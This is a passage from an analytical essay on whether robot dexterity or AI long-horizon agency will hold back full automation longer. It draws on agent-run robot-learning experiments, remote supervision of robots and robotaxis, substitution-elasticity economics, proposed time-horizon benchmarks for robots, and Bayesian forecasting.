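*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents control of real two-armed robots. For each task, people first helped an agent build one program that puts the objects back after an attempt and another that checks whether the attempt worked. The checking program needed only a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. Then, without human help, the agents read research papers, changed the training code, ran the robot, studied the recordings and tried again.

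The agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. The robot was allowed eight retries, so this figure doesn't show factory reliability. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44% of them would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. Xiao and colleagues count retries because recovering from a failure is part of dexterity. This is reasonable for a pin, which the robot can pick up and try again, but less so for a glass, which could break on the first failure.

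Real hardware was also harder than simulation. All three coding agents in the comparison learned to push a T-shaped block into position in a simulator, but two failed with a real robot. One robot needed about five hours to master the task, while eight robots working together needed about two hours, or about 16 robot-hours by my calculation. The robots stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code and caught up on one another's results.

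In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) used much less robot time. Their agent builds a rough simulation of the workspace from a photograph, then invents tasks to test its own control program and fixes the weaknesses they expose. It then tries the real robot five times per task, for about ten minutes in all. After each attempt, it corrects the simulation to match what happened and tests several possible repairs there before choosing one.

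The resulting programs succeeded in 26 of 30 trials on a real robot. They put plates into a box in all ten attempts, folded a towel in eight of ten, and scanned and packed two objects in eight of ten. With only 30 trials, the true success rate could be from about 69% to 96%. Nobody had to demonstrate the tasks, because an agent's reasoning and simulated practice replaced the usual recordings of people. This matters for the 100,000-year data gap. The robot usually folded the towel successfully even though the simulation of it was crude, so simulators may be more useful for training robot hands than Levine and Goldberg expect, at least for jobs that allow a centimetre or so of error.

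Hu and colleagues also have the most direct evidence that better digital agents make better robots. When they replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra on a simulated version of the scanning tasks and kept everything else the same, the success rate rose from 67% to 82%. If other tasks follow this pattern, robots will perform better whenever language models improve, even if nothing else about the robots changes. But this is one comparison on one family of tasks, and the agents still can't steer a robot moment by moment. When one tried, the robot spent over 50 times longer waiting for the model's answers than moving, and it never finished in time.

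Anthropic staff ran a less formal test. In August 2025 they asked two teams of colleagues, none of them roboticists, to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. On the four tasks that both teams completed, the team with AI help took 181 minutes and the team without it took 361. Claude Opus 4.1, the model of the time, couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7 did the same four tasks by itself in under ten minutes. It could find the ball and get the robot behind it, but it couldn't push the ball back in a controlled way. The human teams' programs had also failed at this, although people steering the dog by hand managed it with practice. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked.

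In less than a year, the AI went from useless to 19 times faster than the better team, but only at the software around the robot. Moravec would have expected the physical task of handling the ball to be harder than the software.

Other projects automate single steps of the research. *RF-Agent* (2026) uses language models to write reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour while it practises. This saves an engineer's time, but finding the best formula still takes many costly training runs. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran experiments on four-legged walking in simulation and spent much of its effort on engineering faults. According to *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, people usually still choose what to investigate in projects like these.

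### Why research needs hands too

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI will automate research before everything else. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they review 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists. They judge that only six, such as writing papers and grant applications, need just abstract reasoning. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The other eight involve work such as preparing tissue samples, operating laboratory equipment, and planning and directing studies. An AI able to do all that could also do most ordinary jobs, so Erdil and Barnett expect those jobs to be automated before research.

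The list of 14 tasks supports conclusions about medicine better than conclusions about robotics, because a roboticist does far more programming than a medical scientist. Several of the eight tasks, such as planning a study, also seem to require long-horizon agency more than hands. An AI with excellent agency and no body could therefore do more than six of the 14 tasks, and probably an even larger share of a roboticist's tasks.

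But robotics has a similar problem, because automating research into dexterity already requires a fair amount of dexterity. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a person put the plates and towels back after every real attempt. Xiao and colleagues' robots reset their own scenes, which works because a robot that can insert a pin can usually also pull it out. In plumbing, though, loosening a corroded nut can't be undone, so every attempt uses up a nut and someone has to fit the next one.

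Experiments also take time, however quickly an AI can think. Erdil and Barnett expect this to limit even research on AI itself, where the experiments run on chips. They note that scientists have already automated much of the programming that research requires, yet science has not sped up dramatically. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky concedes a weakness in his own argument that AI could make this century the most important in history. If AI could do 99% of research but not the last 1%, such as running the experiments it proposes, he grants that the last 1% might hold back the rest.

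Suppose, for illustration, that machines master long-horizon agency in 2032 and that robotics would need another ten years at its present pace. If AI made all robotics research three times faster, dexterity would arrive in 2035 instead of 2042. But if half of those ten years consisted of physical trials that AI couldn't speed up, dexterity would take until at least 2037, even if AI did the rest of the work instantly.

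The 2026 experiments suggest that physical trials can take less time. Simulation replaced most of them in *SimEX*, and more robots shortened the wait in *ENPIRE*. Karnofsky, answering his own objection, says AI wouldn't have to automate all of science to have enormous effects. A few activities might be enough, including making robots for mines and factories. Touch sensors and durable fingers will take longer to develop, because someone has to build each version and test it until it wears out.

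Progress in agency would help dexterity far more than the reverse. If agency comes first, it should shorten the wait for dexterity, perhaps by years. If dexterity comes first, robots could build data centres faster, but that wouldn't teach an agent to notice in week six that it made a mistake in week two. A forecaster who expects dexterity to come last should therefore expect a smaller gap than today's rates of progress imply, while one who expects agency to come last has no such reason to adjust.

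### When people supply the missing half

A business can use a machine that has only one of these skills by having a person supply the other. A person can carry out an AI's instructions by hand, or make decisions for a robot that does the physical work.

The first arrangement would let an untrained person do skilled manual work by following directions. The best test so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 laboratory novices. It found no significant benefit from AI help, with a success rate of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without it, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones.

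In Anthropic's robot dog experiment, by contrast, AI help halved the time people needed, but their work was mostly programming. Written advice may help less with work that depends on manual skill, such as plumbing. If so, even an AI with perfect judgment would need skilled tradespeople. People have plenty of dexterity, but the skill these trades require takes years to learn, so dexterity would still hold back their work.

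The second arrangement is already on sale. The robot maker 1X is taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Market Business News reports that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners can schedule remote supervision by an expert for unfamiliar or complicated chores. The expert can supply the judgment that the robot lacks. (An expert who steers the arms directly supplies the skill of movement too, and then the robot is providing little more than a body.)

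Supervision has to be rare for this to make money. If an expert cost $15 an hour, 33 hours of help a month, or just over an hour a day, would use up the whole monthly fee before 1X had paid for the robot. One expert watching ten robots that seldom need help is a good business, but if the expert has to do the washing-up through a headset, 1X is paying for a cleaner's labor and the robot as well.

Remote supervision also turns part of a physical job into remote work. Once a person makes decisions for a cleaning or repair robot through a computer, a digital agent can compete for that work. A company could start with human supervisors and gradually replace them as agents improve, without changing the robot. It would also have recordings of the supervisors' decisions, which are the kind of training data that agents lack.

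### What happened with driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best historical case of machines taking over a physical job while people supply the missing judgment. They also show that an early demonstration can come long before large-scale use. Brooks heard about a car driving itself near Munich in 1987. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and Patel remembers watching a demonstration in his teens in which a car drove to Taco Bell for a meal and back. Large commercial fleets came more than a decade later.

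Levine blames much of the delay in self-driving cars on perception. In 2009, he says, engineers could build a perception system good enough for an impressive demonstration, but hit "a brick wall" when they tried to make it work elsewhere. Machine vision has since improved enormously. He says the cars of 2009 also lacked the common sense that language models can now supply.

Waymo (2026) reported in February that its 3,000 vehicles were providing over 400,000 rides and driving more than four million miles a week. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week. Its cars drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, so they are less efficient than the number of rides suggests.

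Driverless companies typically still have staff who remotely help vehicles through complex situations, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo says its staff give advice and don't drive. The car can reject their suggestions, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Some US staff could move a stopped car forward at two miles an hour to get it out of a traffic lane, but Waymo says this has happened only in training.

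In February about 70 of these assistants were on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. By my calculation, that is about 340 miles of driving for each hour an assistant worked. Even at $30 an hour, their pay would come to less than a dollar a ride. The figures leave out the people who clean, charge and repair the cars, and they don't show how often a car sends a request for help. In February, Senator Markey's office asked Waymo and six other companies how often this happens, and Markey has since called on them to be honest about their "reliance on human help".

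The remote staff's judgment can also fail. TechYes (2026) mentions a few safety incidents connected with remote assistants, including one in Austin in which a Waymo car drove past a school bus.

Self-driving cars still seem to need people for rare judgments, but no longer for perception. They see well enough to cover millions of miles a week, and people now advise them in unusual situations. The evidence is ambiguous, because a car may also request help when it can't identify what is in front of it, and companies don't publish a breakdown of requests by cause. METR's driving figures for Tesla don't separate perception problems from judgment problems either.

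The case is mixed evidence in the wider dispute. It supports the view that judgment can hold back full automation after the physical skill is good enough. But a car never has to handle objects, as a plumber does, and an assistant's judgments take seconds or minutes, not months. The remaining human work also costs little. Under the strict definition, taxi driving isn't fully automated while Waymo still needs those 70 people, but drivers can lose their jobs before it is.

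### What one missing skill does to the whole economy

A few assistants can support a large fleet because help is rarely needed. But when the missing skill makes up a large part of the work, it can limit total output. Economists call tasks that limit output in this way weak links. For example, a restaurant with unlimited free bookkeeping still can't serve more meals than its cooks can make.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, define weak links through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If it is below one, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks produces only finite total output. If it is above one, an economy can make up for a missing task by doing more of the others.

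Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, uses a standard formula to apply this idea to remote work:

Y = [a × R^ρ + (1 − a) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is total output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of other work, a is remote work's share, and σ is the elasticity. The economists Dingel and Neiman found that people can do 37% of US jobs from home and that these jobs earn about 46% of wages, so a can be 0.46. R, N and Y all start at 1.

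Barnett's most pessimistic value for σ is 0.5, which he borrows from studies of food and other goods, since hungry people can't eat furniture. The formula then becomes simple:

Y = 1 / (0.46/R + 0.54/N)

If AI supplies ten times as much remote work, output rises to 1 / (0.046 + 0.54), or 1.71 times its old level. If AI supplies an unlimited amount at no cost, output rises to 1 / 0.54, or 1.85 times. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase, because after that the shortage of people to do all the other work limits output.

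Some of the displaced office workers would take up in-person work. If all of them did, the in-person workforce would grow from 63% of workers to 100%, and output would reach about 2.9 times its old level. This estimate is generous because it assumes that office workers such as accountants can become competent at in-person jobs such as plumbing.

The table adds the reverse case, in which robots do all the in-person work for free and people do the remote work. It also includes an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for labour and machinery in US manufacturing that Erdil and Barnett cite. I calculated all the figures with Barnett's formula.

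| What becomes free and unlimited | Do displaced workers move? | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | No | 1.85 times | 4.2 times |
| Remote work | Yes, all of them | 2.9 times | 6.7 times |
| In-person work | No | 2.17 times | 6.1 times |
| In-person work | Yes, all of them | 5.9 times | 16.5 times |

The figures in the table depend more on the elasticity than on which half AI automates. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.7 more than doubles every figure, and nobody has measured it for remote and in-person work.

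Barnett thinks both values are too low. About a third of US workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9%, and he attributes much of that drop to people who stopped working altogether. He also cites a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, which measures how easily one group can replace the other. Most estimates were between 1 and 3, and the true value may be nearer 4. With an elasticity of 10, he finds that automating remote work could make the economy more than ten times larger.

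The pandemic is weak evidence for this. It showed that accountants can work from home, but not that more accounting can replace cooks or nurses, many of whom kept going to work. Barnett acknowledges another reading, that a large share of work could always have been done remotely. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity below one and get a far slower result. In their main simulation, the acceleration due to automation adds only 4% to output by 2040 and 19% by 2060. They call their paper very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry was already automated.

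In the reverse case, the table overstates what dexterity alone would achieve. This case looks more valuable because in-person jobs pay more in total, but much in-person work, such as teaching, reception and security, needs little dexterity. Other in-person work, such as home care, requires long-horizon agency as well as dexterity.

For the same reason, the 1.85 figure probably overstates how tightly dexterity would limit the economy once machines had long-horizon agency. Suppose only half of in-person wages, or 27% of all wages, paid for work that needs skilled hands, and machines could do everything else for nothing. Output could then rise to 3.7 times its old level (1 / 0.27), even with an elasticity of 0.5 and nobody changing jobs. The 27% is invented, because Dingel and Neiman sorted jobs by where people can do them, which doesn't show how much of the work needs skilled hands.

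A weak link also gives companies a reason to remove it. In the first row of the table, where the elasticity is 0.5, all the income goes to people who do in-person work, and their wages rise about 3.4-fold. A plumbing robot that costs three times a plumber's present wage is too expensive to count as full automation today, but it would be cheap enough after that rise.

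## Tests that would show which constraint lasts longer

Researchers measure AI's progress on digital projects by how long the work would take a person, but they mostly report robots' progress as success rates on tasks of very different difficulty. Until someone puts both on one scale, it is hard to say which skill is further from full automation, let alone which is approaching it faster.

### A common scale

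*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes measuring a robot's work by how long a skilled person would need to do it, as METR does for software, and reporting the robot's own time and any human help separately. The separation matters because robots can be much slower than people. In one test by the research firm Artificial Analysis, coding agents controlling a real robot arm took about 30 minutes on tasks that a person finishes in 20 seconds.

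Nobody seems to have published such a horizon for robots that handle objects. The closest measure is probably the score used with CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that gives a robot five instructions in a row. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) defines this score as the average number of instructions the robot completes before its first mistake. The score can't go above five, and it doesn't account for how long a person would take.

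A proper test might start with 200 manual tasks that plumbers, cleaners and carers do at work, lasting from ten seconds to a full day. Researchers would time skilled people on each task, then have robots attempt every task several times in unfamiliar settings. They would fit METR's curve to the results and read off the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons. The 99% horizon would take a long time to measure, because showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. For a repair that takes a person an hour, a robot three to ten times slower would need 900 to 3,000 hours to make those attempts.

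The rules would have to be strict, because small changes in a robot test can swamp the result. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives several examples:

- Many simulations pause while the model thinks. On hard routes in RT-Safe, a simulated test set in city streets, models completed 19.8% of runs safely with pauses and 0.7% without them.
- One system's success rate on the RoboDojo benchmark fell from 47.1% to 1.0% under the benchmark's own step limit, because nearly all its successes had come later.
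- Another system's RoboDojo score fell from 83.2 to 63.5 when its tools stopped revealing whether it had succeeded.

### A rough conversion

Existing results allow a crude estimate. Leju's Kuavo robot succeeds about 98% of the time on a factory cycle that takes a skilled worker 15 seconds. If its failures are independent, its chance of completing n cycles in a row is 0.98^n. That falls to one half at

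n = ln(0.5) / ln(0.98) ≈ 34 cycles

or just under nine minutes of human time. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon on software was at least 16 hours, roughly 110 times longer.

The table does the same for other robots from earlier sections. I calculated all the horizons, guessed the human times for the two household chores, and inferred the napkin time from the robot's pace.

| Robot and task | Success rate | Human time | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
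|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuavo, one factory cycle | 98% | 15 s | 9 min | 2.8 min | 7 s |
| DYNA, one napkin | 99.4% | About 1 min | 1.9 h | 37 min | 1.7 min |
| Helix 2.5, making a bed in an unfamiliar home | 67% | 2 min | 3.5 min | 1.1 min | 3 s |
| Helix 2.5, tidying about 14 toys in an unfamiliar home | 40% | 45 s | 34 s | 11 s | 0.5 s |

The longest horizon in the table is about 200 times the shortest, so the choice of task matters more than the gap between Kuavo and the software agents. The napkin row is also uncertain, because DYNA's 50% horizon drops from nearly two hours to 19 minutes if a person needs only ten seconds per napkin.

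A worse problem with the comparison is that METR wouldn't count 34 identical cycles as one nine-minute task, because they don't depend on one another. Strictly, Kuavo has shown only that it can do a 15-second task 98% of the time. When a benchmark publishes only an overall score, METR assumes that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on average in METR's own suite. Applying that assumption to Kuavo gives a 50% horizon of about 22 minutes. The true figure could easily lie outside the range from 9 to 22 minutes, since Kuavo may not be able to do any other task.

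Robots can also repair some failures. If Kuavo recovered half of its failed cycles by retrying, the constant-failure estimate would double to 17 minutes. Software agents reached their 16 hours on tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading. The discounts worked out earlier cut a 40-hour software horizon to between 22 minutes and 1.2 hours of an employee's time, at 80% success. That is only 8 to 26 times Kuavo's 80% horizon. Kuavo's horizon would also need a discount, though, because its factory is far tidier than a customer's kitchen.

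Robots and software agents don't need the same horizon. A plumber's visit may last an hour, while replacing a hospital's appointment system takes months. If the failure rate is constant, a robot needs a 50% horizon of about 69 hours to complete a one-hour job 99% of the time. That is nine doublings from Kuavo's nine minutes, or about 13 from the 34 seconds in the toy test. Software agents also need about 13 doublings to complete a 2,000-hour project 99% of the time. So robots may not need more doublings than software agents, even though their current horizons are much shorter.

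The order then depends on how fast robots' horizons double in unfamiliar settings, which nobody has measured. Xiaomi's nut-installing robot went from 90.2% to 98% in four months, which implies that its horizon doubled about every seven weeks. That is faster than any estimate for software, but it comes from one task in one factory.

### Which robot benchmarks could serve

Most robot benchmarks use tasks too short to show much about how long a task a robot can complete. *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recorded demonstrations average 13 seconds in RoboTwin 2.0 and 40 seconds in RoboCasa365, two widely used simulations. BEHAVIOR-1K is the exception, with 1,000 household activities and demonstrations averaging 397 seconds (nearly seven minutes). It is therefore the best existing source of longer tasks, but someone would still have to time people doing them by hand,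 because steering a simulated robot is slower.

RoboArena and RoboChallenge both test models on real robots. In RoboArena, testers at several laboratories choose their own tasks and compare models in pairs to produce a ranking, but the top-ranked model could still fail most of the time. RoboChallenge lets developers run their models remotely on standard machines, so it could report success rates against the time people take to do each task, if someone added those timings. It would also need many repetitions, since results on the same task vary with the person who sets up the objects.

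eWeek's *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 Tests Humanoid Robots in Real-World Settings* describes another promising design, in which robots fetch products in a supermarket. The organisers move the products around at random, and the robots have to cope with dropped items and failed grasps. Running it in twenty shops the developers had never visited would come close to the unfamiliar settings that this dispute turns on.

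The table gives recent best scores on simulated benchmarks. The LIBERO score comes from *Roboclock* (2026), which also introduces 60 time-limited tasks because high scores on older benchmarks are weak evidence that a robot can react in time.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 130 tabletop tasks | 98.5% |
| RoboDojo | 42 tasks, many needing memory, precision or two arms | 85.0%, with written guidance for each task |
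| Mind2Act World | 30 tabletop tasks that test memory and handling separately and together | 34.6% |
| RoboQuest | Kitchen tasks in which the robot must look for what it needs | 23.2% |
| RobotWorld | Tasks from the tabletop to outdoors | 19.0% |

GPT-6 Astra achieved the last four. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* collects the same model's results on RoboDojo, which start at 22.48%. The results differ because each team allowed the model different tools, hints, examples and time. A forecast such as "robots will reach 90% on RoboDojo by 2028" would therefore be nearly worthless unless the forecaster also specified the set-up.

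Mind2Act World is the most useful of the five for this dispute because its design can show which ability is missing. Ten tasks require memory but only simple movements, ten state exactly what to do but require precise or well-timed movements, and ten combine the two. Astra's success rate was 52.7% on the memory tasks, 39.0% on the movement tasks and 12.0% on the combined ones. If a combined task needed one independent success of each kind, the expected rate would be about 21%. Huang and colleagues conclude that connecting reasoning to action is a separate problem. However, the combined tasks may just be harder, and remembering a card's position for a minute tests only a small part of what running a project for months requires.

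Benjie Holson's household challenges test more natural work. In September 2025, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* set fifteen chores in five groups, covering doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs. To win a medal, a general-purpose robot must do a chore on its own, taking no more than ten times as long as Holson, and the video must be uncut and at normal speed.

Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, and Holson cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He had thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing, but the robots did both with cameras. A camera at the wrist shows how far the knife squashes the bread, which lets the model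 roughly estimate the force. This counts against the strong form of Brooks's argument about touch.

However, one good video is enough to win a medal. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports the 52% average success rate mentioned earlier for these chores. Holson also warns that a robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. The challenges would be a much better test if somebody ran each chore 20 times in 20 homes and published every attempt. Organisers working with NIST, the US standards institute, have another chance to set such rules at the IEEE Humanoids conference in Santa Clara on 6–9 December 2026, where they plan to show a range of humanoid challenges, according to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

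### Replacing half of the machine with a person

Benchmarks record that a machine failed, but often not which skill it lacked. Researchers could find out more directly by replacing one part of the system with a person. Suppose they send the following teams to fix similar leaking sinks.

| Who decides what to do | Who does the physical work | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Plumber | Plumber | How long the job takes, for comparison |
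| Plumber | Plumber steering a robot | The robot's hardware is good enough |
| Plumber, giving spoken instructions | Robot moving by itself | The robot is dexterous enough |
| AI | Untrained person | The AI has enough judgment for this job |
| AI | Robot moving by itself | Neither skill still holds back this job |

Some evidence already suggests that control, rather than hardware, is the limit on easier tasks. *RoboEval* (2025) uses human teleoperation as its upper bound, and even the fastest robot models were three to ten times slower than the human operators. In *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026), human operators scored 85.4% on tasks with short deadlines, while an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol scored zero in real time. Treating the agent's computation as 100 times faster raised its score to 46.1%. Slow computation therefore explained a bit more than half of the gap, and faster chips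 alone wouldn't have closed the rest.

If the plumber fails, the cause could be the robot's fingers or the missing sense of touch. Researchers could separate these causes by having the plumber hold the robot's gripper like a pair of tongs and attempt the repair while watching through the robot's camera. If the repair then succeeds, the gripper is adequate and the remote controls caused the failure.

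Sometimes the hardware limit is obvious. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt Holson's dress-shirt task because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, which training could not have fixed. Its robot also needed a metal tool to peel an orange. *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports a later company claim that Xingdong Era's robot peeled oranges with its hands alone. If that claim is right, the second limit was specific to Physical Intelligence's robot.

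Teleoperation replaces the robot's judgment as well as its movements. Spoken instructions avoid this problem because the plumber supplies only the decisions. Physical Intelligence ran a small version of this experiment, and its robot nearly always succeeded at the air-fryer task when a person talked it through the steps.

The reverse test would have an AI direct an untrained person through a camera and an earpiece. If the repair passes inspection and is still dry three months later, agency isn't the limit for that kind of job. The person would have to follow instructions literally and record every time they used their own common sense. Otherwise, they might supply the judgment being tested without the researchers noticing. A comparison group with ordinary web search would show how much of the success was due to the AI. By my calculation, detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%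 would take about 90 people in each group.

Failure would again be ambiguous, since an untrained person may lack the manual skill to start a thread on a corroded pipe. The trial with laboratory novices mentioned earlier had this weakness. Adding a group of experienced plumbers who do only and exactly what the AI tells them would fix it. If the plumbers succeed where the untrained people fail, the failures come from a lack of manual skill.

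An hour-long repair is a poor test of long-horizon agency. A better test would be to have an AI direct a project such as a six-week kitchen renovation, with tradespeople doing the physical work. The AI would have to order the cabinets in time, notice when the electrician's mistake affects the tiler, and find out what the owner wants when the budget runs short. Researchers could compare the delays, costs and complaints with those of renovations that people manage. If the AI did as well over 50 such projects, it would be hard to argue that building sites still need people because AI lacks long-horizon agency.

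### Observations that would favour one answer

The thresholds below are mine. I left a gap between the two columns in each row because results in the middle wouldn't favour either answer by much.

| Observation | Date | Expected if dexterity holds back full automation longer | Expected if agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on messy digital work, with human reviewers and an employee's hours as the measure | End of 2028 | At least 16 hours | Under 4 hours |
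| Times per eight-hour shift that a person must fix a physical failure, with robots doing mixed jobs in unfamiliar settings | End of 2029 | More than 10 | Fewer than 1, while robots still often need people's judgment |
| Full cost per accepted job, compared with a person's | End of 2030 | AI costs less for a 40-hour digital project, and robots cost at least twice as much for a one-hour repair | Robots cost less for the repair, and AI with its supervisors costs at least twice as much for the project |
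| Hourly wages in skilled manual jobs, relative to wages for running long projects remotely | 2026 to 2031 | Rise by at least 15% | Fall by at least 15% |

The first row starts from the discounted horizon of 22 minutes to 1.2 hours. If this horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 28 to 90 hours by the end of 2028, but if it doubled once a year, it would still be under six hours. Erdil's warning about extrapolation applies to such thresholds, because a straight line through today's low scores could put success decades or centuries away.

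For the second row, companies would have to record why each intervention happened. A call for help should count towards dexterity if the robot dropped a wrench, and towards agency if it can't tell whether the customer wants the old tap back.

The cost in the third row has to include failed attempts, checking and repairs. In RoboQuest, for example, an average attempt with Astra cost $11.29 and took 54 minutes, but only 23.2% succeeded. If failures cost as much as successes, each completed kitchen task cost about $49, not including the cost of a physical robot.

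Wages are the weakest evidence in the table. A boom in data centres could raise electricians' wages by creating a shortage, and wages respond to adoption, which may come years after machines can do the work. For agency, the relevant wages are those of people who run long projects, because average pay in remote work could fall if AI took over only short tasks, even while agency was still the binding constraint.

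### How far one result should move a reader

Suppose a reader starts with even odds between the two answers. By the end of 2028 the 80% horizon on messy digital work has passed 16 hours. The reader thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if dexterity holds back full automation longer, and a 20% chance if agency does. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or three, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

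1:1 × 3 = 3:1

The reader's estimate that dexterity will be the later skill is now 75%, or odds of 3:1. A second, independent result of the same strength would make the odds 9:1, or 90%, but results are rarely independent. A fall in the cost of digital projects would partly reflect the same improvement in horizons, so the reader might give it a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, which would bring the odds to 3.9:1, or about 80%.

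If the horizon has not passed 16 hours by the deadline, the probability that dexterity will hold back full automation longer falls from 50% to 33%. This is because, on the same assumptions, a miss has a 40% chance if dexterity is the longer constraint and an 80% chance if agency is.

Machines might also master both skills at about the same time. Suppose the starting probabilities are 40% that dexterity comes later, 40% that agency does and 20% that they tie, and that the horizon has a 40% chance of passing 16 hours if they tie. If it passes 16 hours, the probabilities become 60% for dexterity, 20% for agency and 20% for a tie.

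Many impressive results are about equally likely whichever constraint lasts longer, so they do little to settle the question. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that two humanoids ran 100 metres in less time than Usain Bolt's record in August 2026. Sprinting requires neither handling objects nor carrying out a long project, and SBS reports that just over 40% of events at the games required autonomy. Xingdong Era's claim to have beaten Physical Intelligence's times on three of Holson's chores by 25–35% is also weak evidence, because both sides expect robots to get faster at tasks they have practised.

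Another record on tidy software tasks also wouldn't help settle the question, because people who expect agency to come last already accept that AI does well when a program can check the answer. Their doubts are about work that no program can check. If robots are still clumsy in 2027, that wouldn't support the people who expect dexterity to come last either, since almost everyone predicts it.
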